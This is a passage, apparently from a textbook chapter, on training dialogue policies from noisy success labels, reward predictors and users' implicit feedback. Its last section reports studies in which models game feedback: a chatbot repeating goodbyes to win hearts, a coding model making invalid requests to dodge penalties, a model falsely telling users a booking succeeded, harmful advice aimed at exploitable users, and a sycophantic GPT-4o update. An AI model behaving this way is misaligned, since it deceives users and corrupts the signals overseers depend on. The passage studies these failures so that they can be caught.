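| With fewer confirmations | 70.5% | 4.44 | 0.482 |
| With both changes | 75.3% | 4.98 | 0.504 |
| Learned policy | 76.7% | 5.10 | 0.512 |

One question about the area accounts for most of the improvement. It raises the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. It also adds 0.58 turns to the average dialogue, which reduces the reward by as much as a 2.9-point drop in the success rate would.

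The revised rules are within 1.4 points of the learned policy. If each rate comes from 5,000 dialogues, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.7 points, so the two may be equally good. Also, 76.7% is the rate for one selected policy. The full method averaged 75.1% at the end of training, slightly below the revised rules.

For a task this small, the result weakens the case for learning on live calls. A company could train a network against a simulator, study where its choices differ from the rules, and deploy improved rules without exposing callers to a policy that is still changing. It could try each new rule on a share of calls first and remove it if the success rate fell. People can also read and check the rules, which is difficult with a network's weights.

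Learning was still needed to find the improvements. Chen and colleagues point out that the original rules treated all slots alike, and that rules for particular slots are hard to design at the outset. Their comparison was manageable because 16 actions give only 256 possible pairs of choices. With thousands of actions, or a policy whose choices depend on a long history, a person might not find a simple rule behind the disagreements.

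The new rules also came from the same simulator that tested them. If real callers don't care about the area, the extra question will annoy them, and more simulated training would not reveal this. The case for live learning is strongest when callers differ from the simulator or change their habits over time, and this experiment included neither situation.

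## Find out whether a live dialogue succeeded

Most of the reward for a call depends on whether it succeeded. When researchers assign the caller a task, they can check the result against it, but on a public line only the caller knows the goal. The operator can ask for a rating at the end, but many callers will not give one, and some ratings will be wrong.

### Why ratings are missing or wrong

In *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Su, Gašić and Young (2018) explain that callers often hang up as soon as they have the information they need. Those who stay may report success out of politeness. Paid callers also forget parts of their task, or worry that their answers will affect their pay.

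Missing ratings distort the estimated success rate if satisfied and dissatisfied callers respond at different rates. Suppose 700 of 1,000 calls succeed, and 10% of satisfied callers and 30% of dissatisfied callers leave a rating. The operator then has 70 good ratings and 90 bad ones, so the estimate is 44% instead of 70%. Counting silence as failure, as in Chang and colleagues' simulations with 30% feedback, lowers the estimate further.

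Checking a call against an assigned task is not fully reliable either. A caller told to get a restaurant's phone number and address may ask only for the phone number. The check then records a failure, even though the system answered everything the caller asked. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that paid callers depart from their task in at least 20% of dialogues.

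### How wrong labels lengthen early training

In an earlier example, confirming led to success 70% of the time and offering at once 60% of the time, and it took about 180 tries of each action to tell them apart. Now suppose the system records a success as a failure with probability α, and a failure as a success with probability β. The success rate it records is

recorded rate = β + (1 − α − β) × true rate

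so the difference between the two actions shrinks by a factor of 1 − α − β. The table assumes that both kinds of error are equally common.

| Wrong labels | Confirming, recorded | Offering, recorded | Difference | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 180 |
| 10% | 66% | 58% | 8 points | 290 |
| 20% | 62% | 56% | 6 points | 540 |
| 30% | 58% | 54% | 4 points | 1,230 |

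The number of tries rises this steeply because it depends on the square of the difference. Errors in only one direction have a similar effect. In the 2011 Cambridge trial, callers marked 57% of incomplete dialogues as successful. With β = 0.57 and no errors the other way, the difference falls to 4.3 points and the system needs about 550 tries. A failure predictor that calls in a teacher during the dialogue, like Chang and colleagues', learns from the same labels, including their errors.

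More data cannot correct every effect of wrong labels. If 20% of successes are labelled as failures and 20% of failures as successes, a real success raises the expected reward by only 12 points instead of 20. An extra question then increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 8.3 percentage points, up from 5, so the policy will skip some questions that would have helped callers.

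Errors in reported success do more damage if their rate depends on the system's action. Suppose an immediate offer truly succeeds in 60% of calls and confirming first succeeds in 70%. Callers who get an immediate offer report half of the failures as successes, because a wrong restaurant sounds plausible, while callers who heard a confirmation first report only a tenth of failures as successes. The recorded success rate is then 80% for offering and 73% for confirming, so the worse action looks better, and more calls make the system more confident in the wrong ranking.

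### Predicting success from the dialogue itself

In 2015, Su and colleagues replaced the caller's rating with the output of a recurrent neural network, which processes a dialogue one turn at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier turns. For each turn it receives 617 numbers: 575 for the belief state, 21 for the caller's most likely dialogue act, 20 for the system's action and one for the turn number. After the last turn it outputs a probability of success, and the system gets its 20 points if that probability is above 0.5.

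The network learned from simulated dialogues, in which the user's goal is known. The simulated user asks for everything its goal requires, so each dialogue's success label shows whether the system supplied what the user asked for. The researchers expected the network to judge dialogues with real people by the same standard, without being told their goals. After training on 18,000 simulated dialogues, it classified more than 93% of new ones correctly, and it still worked reasonably well after training on only 1,000.

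They then trained three policies on 500 live dialogues each, using the network's output as the reward. Three other policies learned only from dialogues in which the caller's rating agreed with the task check. That method needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones, while training with the network could use every dialogue.

In 300 test calls per method, callers rated 89.5% of dialogues successful with policies trained on the network's rewards and 84.9% with the other policies. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 10 percentage points, so the network was probably at least as good a source of reward.

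Accepting some wrong labels can be better than discarding calls. If the system in the example above discards 350 of every 850 dialogues, it needs about 306 calls per action instead of 180, even if all the remaining labels are right. If it keeps every dialogue and 7% of the labels are wrong in each direction, it needs about 250.

However, the network's 93% accuracy was measured on simulated dialogues. Su and colleagues later found that when a dialogue was failing, simulated users mostly kept going until the 30-turn limit, whereas people hung up when they lost patience. A network that has learned to associate failure with length could therefore classify an angry caller's quick hang-up as a success.

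### Asking the caller only when the system is unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) removed the need for a simulator. Their success predictor learns from callers' ratings while the policy learns what to say, and the system asks for a rating only when the predictor is uncertain.

Dialogues vary in length, so a neural network first compresses each one into 64 numbers. An encoder processes the turns forwards and backwards and averages the results, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the turns from that average. The researchers trained the network on 8,565 recorded dialogues with paid callers, which needed no success labels.

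A Gaussian process then predicts the outcome of a new dialogue from the ratings of dialogues with similar summaries. It produces a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts them into a probability:

probability of success = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a value between 0 and 1. The system asks for a rating if the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose two dialogues both have a mean score of 1.5. One resembles many rated dialogues and has a variance of 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.89, so the system does not ask. The other is unusual and has a variance of 3, which gives 0.77, so the system asks. The model also allows for noise in the ratings, so one careless rating has less influence when callers rated similar dialogues differently.

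In 850 calls, the system put the question to about 150 callers per policy, so more than 80% of callers didn't have to answer it. The table compares callers' ratings of the calls during training, with one standard error.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agreed with the task check | 85.0 ± 2.1% | – |
| Network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 ± 1.8% | – |
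| Every caller's rating | 90.7 ± 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0% |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | 91.7 ± 1.6% | 90.9 ± 0.9% |

Between calls 400 and 500, the last three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Over the next 350 calls, the Gaussian process did significantly better than learning from every rating, which Su and colleagues attribute to the way it allows for noise. The table measures success by callers' ratings, so it contains some of the errors the method is supposed to filter out.

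The predictor was much better at recognising successes than failures. It classified 2,096 dialogues without asking, and about 95% of its answers matched the callers' ratings. But it recognised only 52% of the 204 dialogues that callers had rated as failures, so the policy got a reward for roughly 98 failed dialogues. Some of those callers may have been mistaken, but if all of them were correct, the difference between two actions shrinks by nearly half in such dialogues, and the 180 tries become about 440. When most calls succeed, a predictor can be accurate overall and still give the policy little information about what causes failures.

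The policies began at random in both studies, so paid callers again dealt with the early failures. In the 2016 study, the system also asked nearly all early callers for a rating, because it narrowed the range of uncertainty only gradually over the first 50 calls. A company could instead collect ratings while its existing rules handle the calls, and train the predictor before the new policy takes over. The predictor would still need some ratings of the new policy's calls, because that policy will make mistakes the rules never made.

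### Signals in what users do next

Owners of chatbots and coding assistants now also look for evidence of success in users' ordinary behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations in which users rephrased a request, pointed out an error, supplied a correction, asked for missing information or praised the reply. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages.

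Detecting this feedback automatically is difficult. With an improved prompt, the language model GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of it, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Abandoned calls are also hard to interpret, because people hang up when they have what they need and when they have given up.

Even correctly detected feedback can be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests. They also trained two small models to favour replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints, with mixed results. After training on one set of conversations, one model's score on long, complex questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while the other's score on a test of short questions rose from 3.1 to 3.9.

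In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported better results from training a coding model on signals such as whether users keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The company can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In live comparisons, users kept edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own figures, and a programmer can judge an edit more directly than a caller can judge whether a recommended restaurant is in the right price range.

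### When the policy learns to please the signal

A signal that tracks good service may stop doing so once a policy trains on it. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on this signal, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

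The researchers then added the prediction to the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A restaurant line trained this way might drop the confirmations that its callers need. With a smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness still fell by 4%.

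A system can also learn to exploit a rule that discards unclear outcomes. Cursor originally left out examples in which its model made an invalid request to another program. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, until they changed the reward again.

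Keeping only dialogues where the rating and the task check agree could have a similar effect. Suppose that, in 100 calls each, clear offers lead to 50 successes and 50 failures, while vague offers lead to 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 unclear outcomes, which the system discards. Vague offers help fewer callers, but their recorded success rate is 40/60, or 67%, compared with 50% for clear offers.

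A policy can also get good ratings by deceiving the caller. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking program returned an error that the users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings if the model told them about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking. The noise model in a success predictor would not solve this, because the users rate consistently and honestly but don't yet know that the booking failed.

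In another of their tasks, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and give them such advice while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the harm. Filtering the training conversations with a second language model helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The model became noticeably more likely to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

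An operator therefore needs evidence of success that is not used in training. For bookings, the company can check its own records. For restaurant enquiries, someone can listen to a random sample of the calls that the predictor marked as successful. If 15 out of 100 sampled calls had failed, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points either way. If the share of failures clearly rises from one version of the policy to the next while the recorded success rate also rises, the operator should stop the updates and go back to the earlier version.
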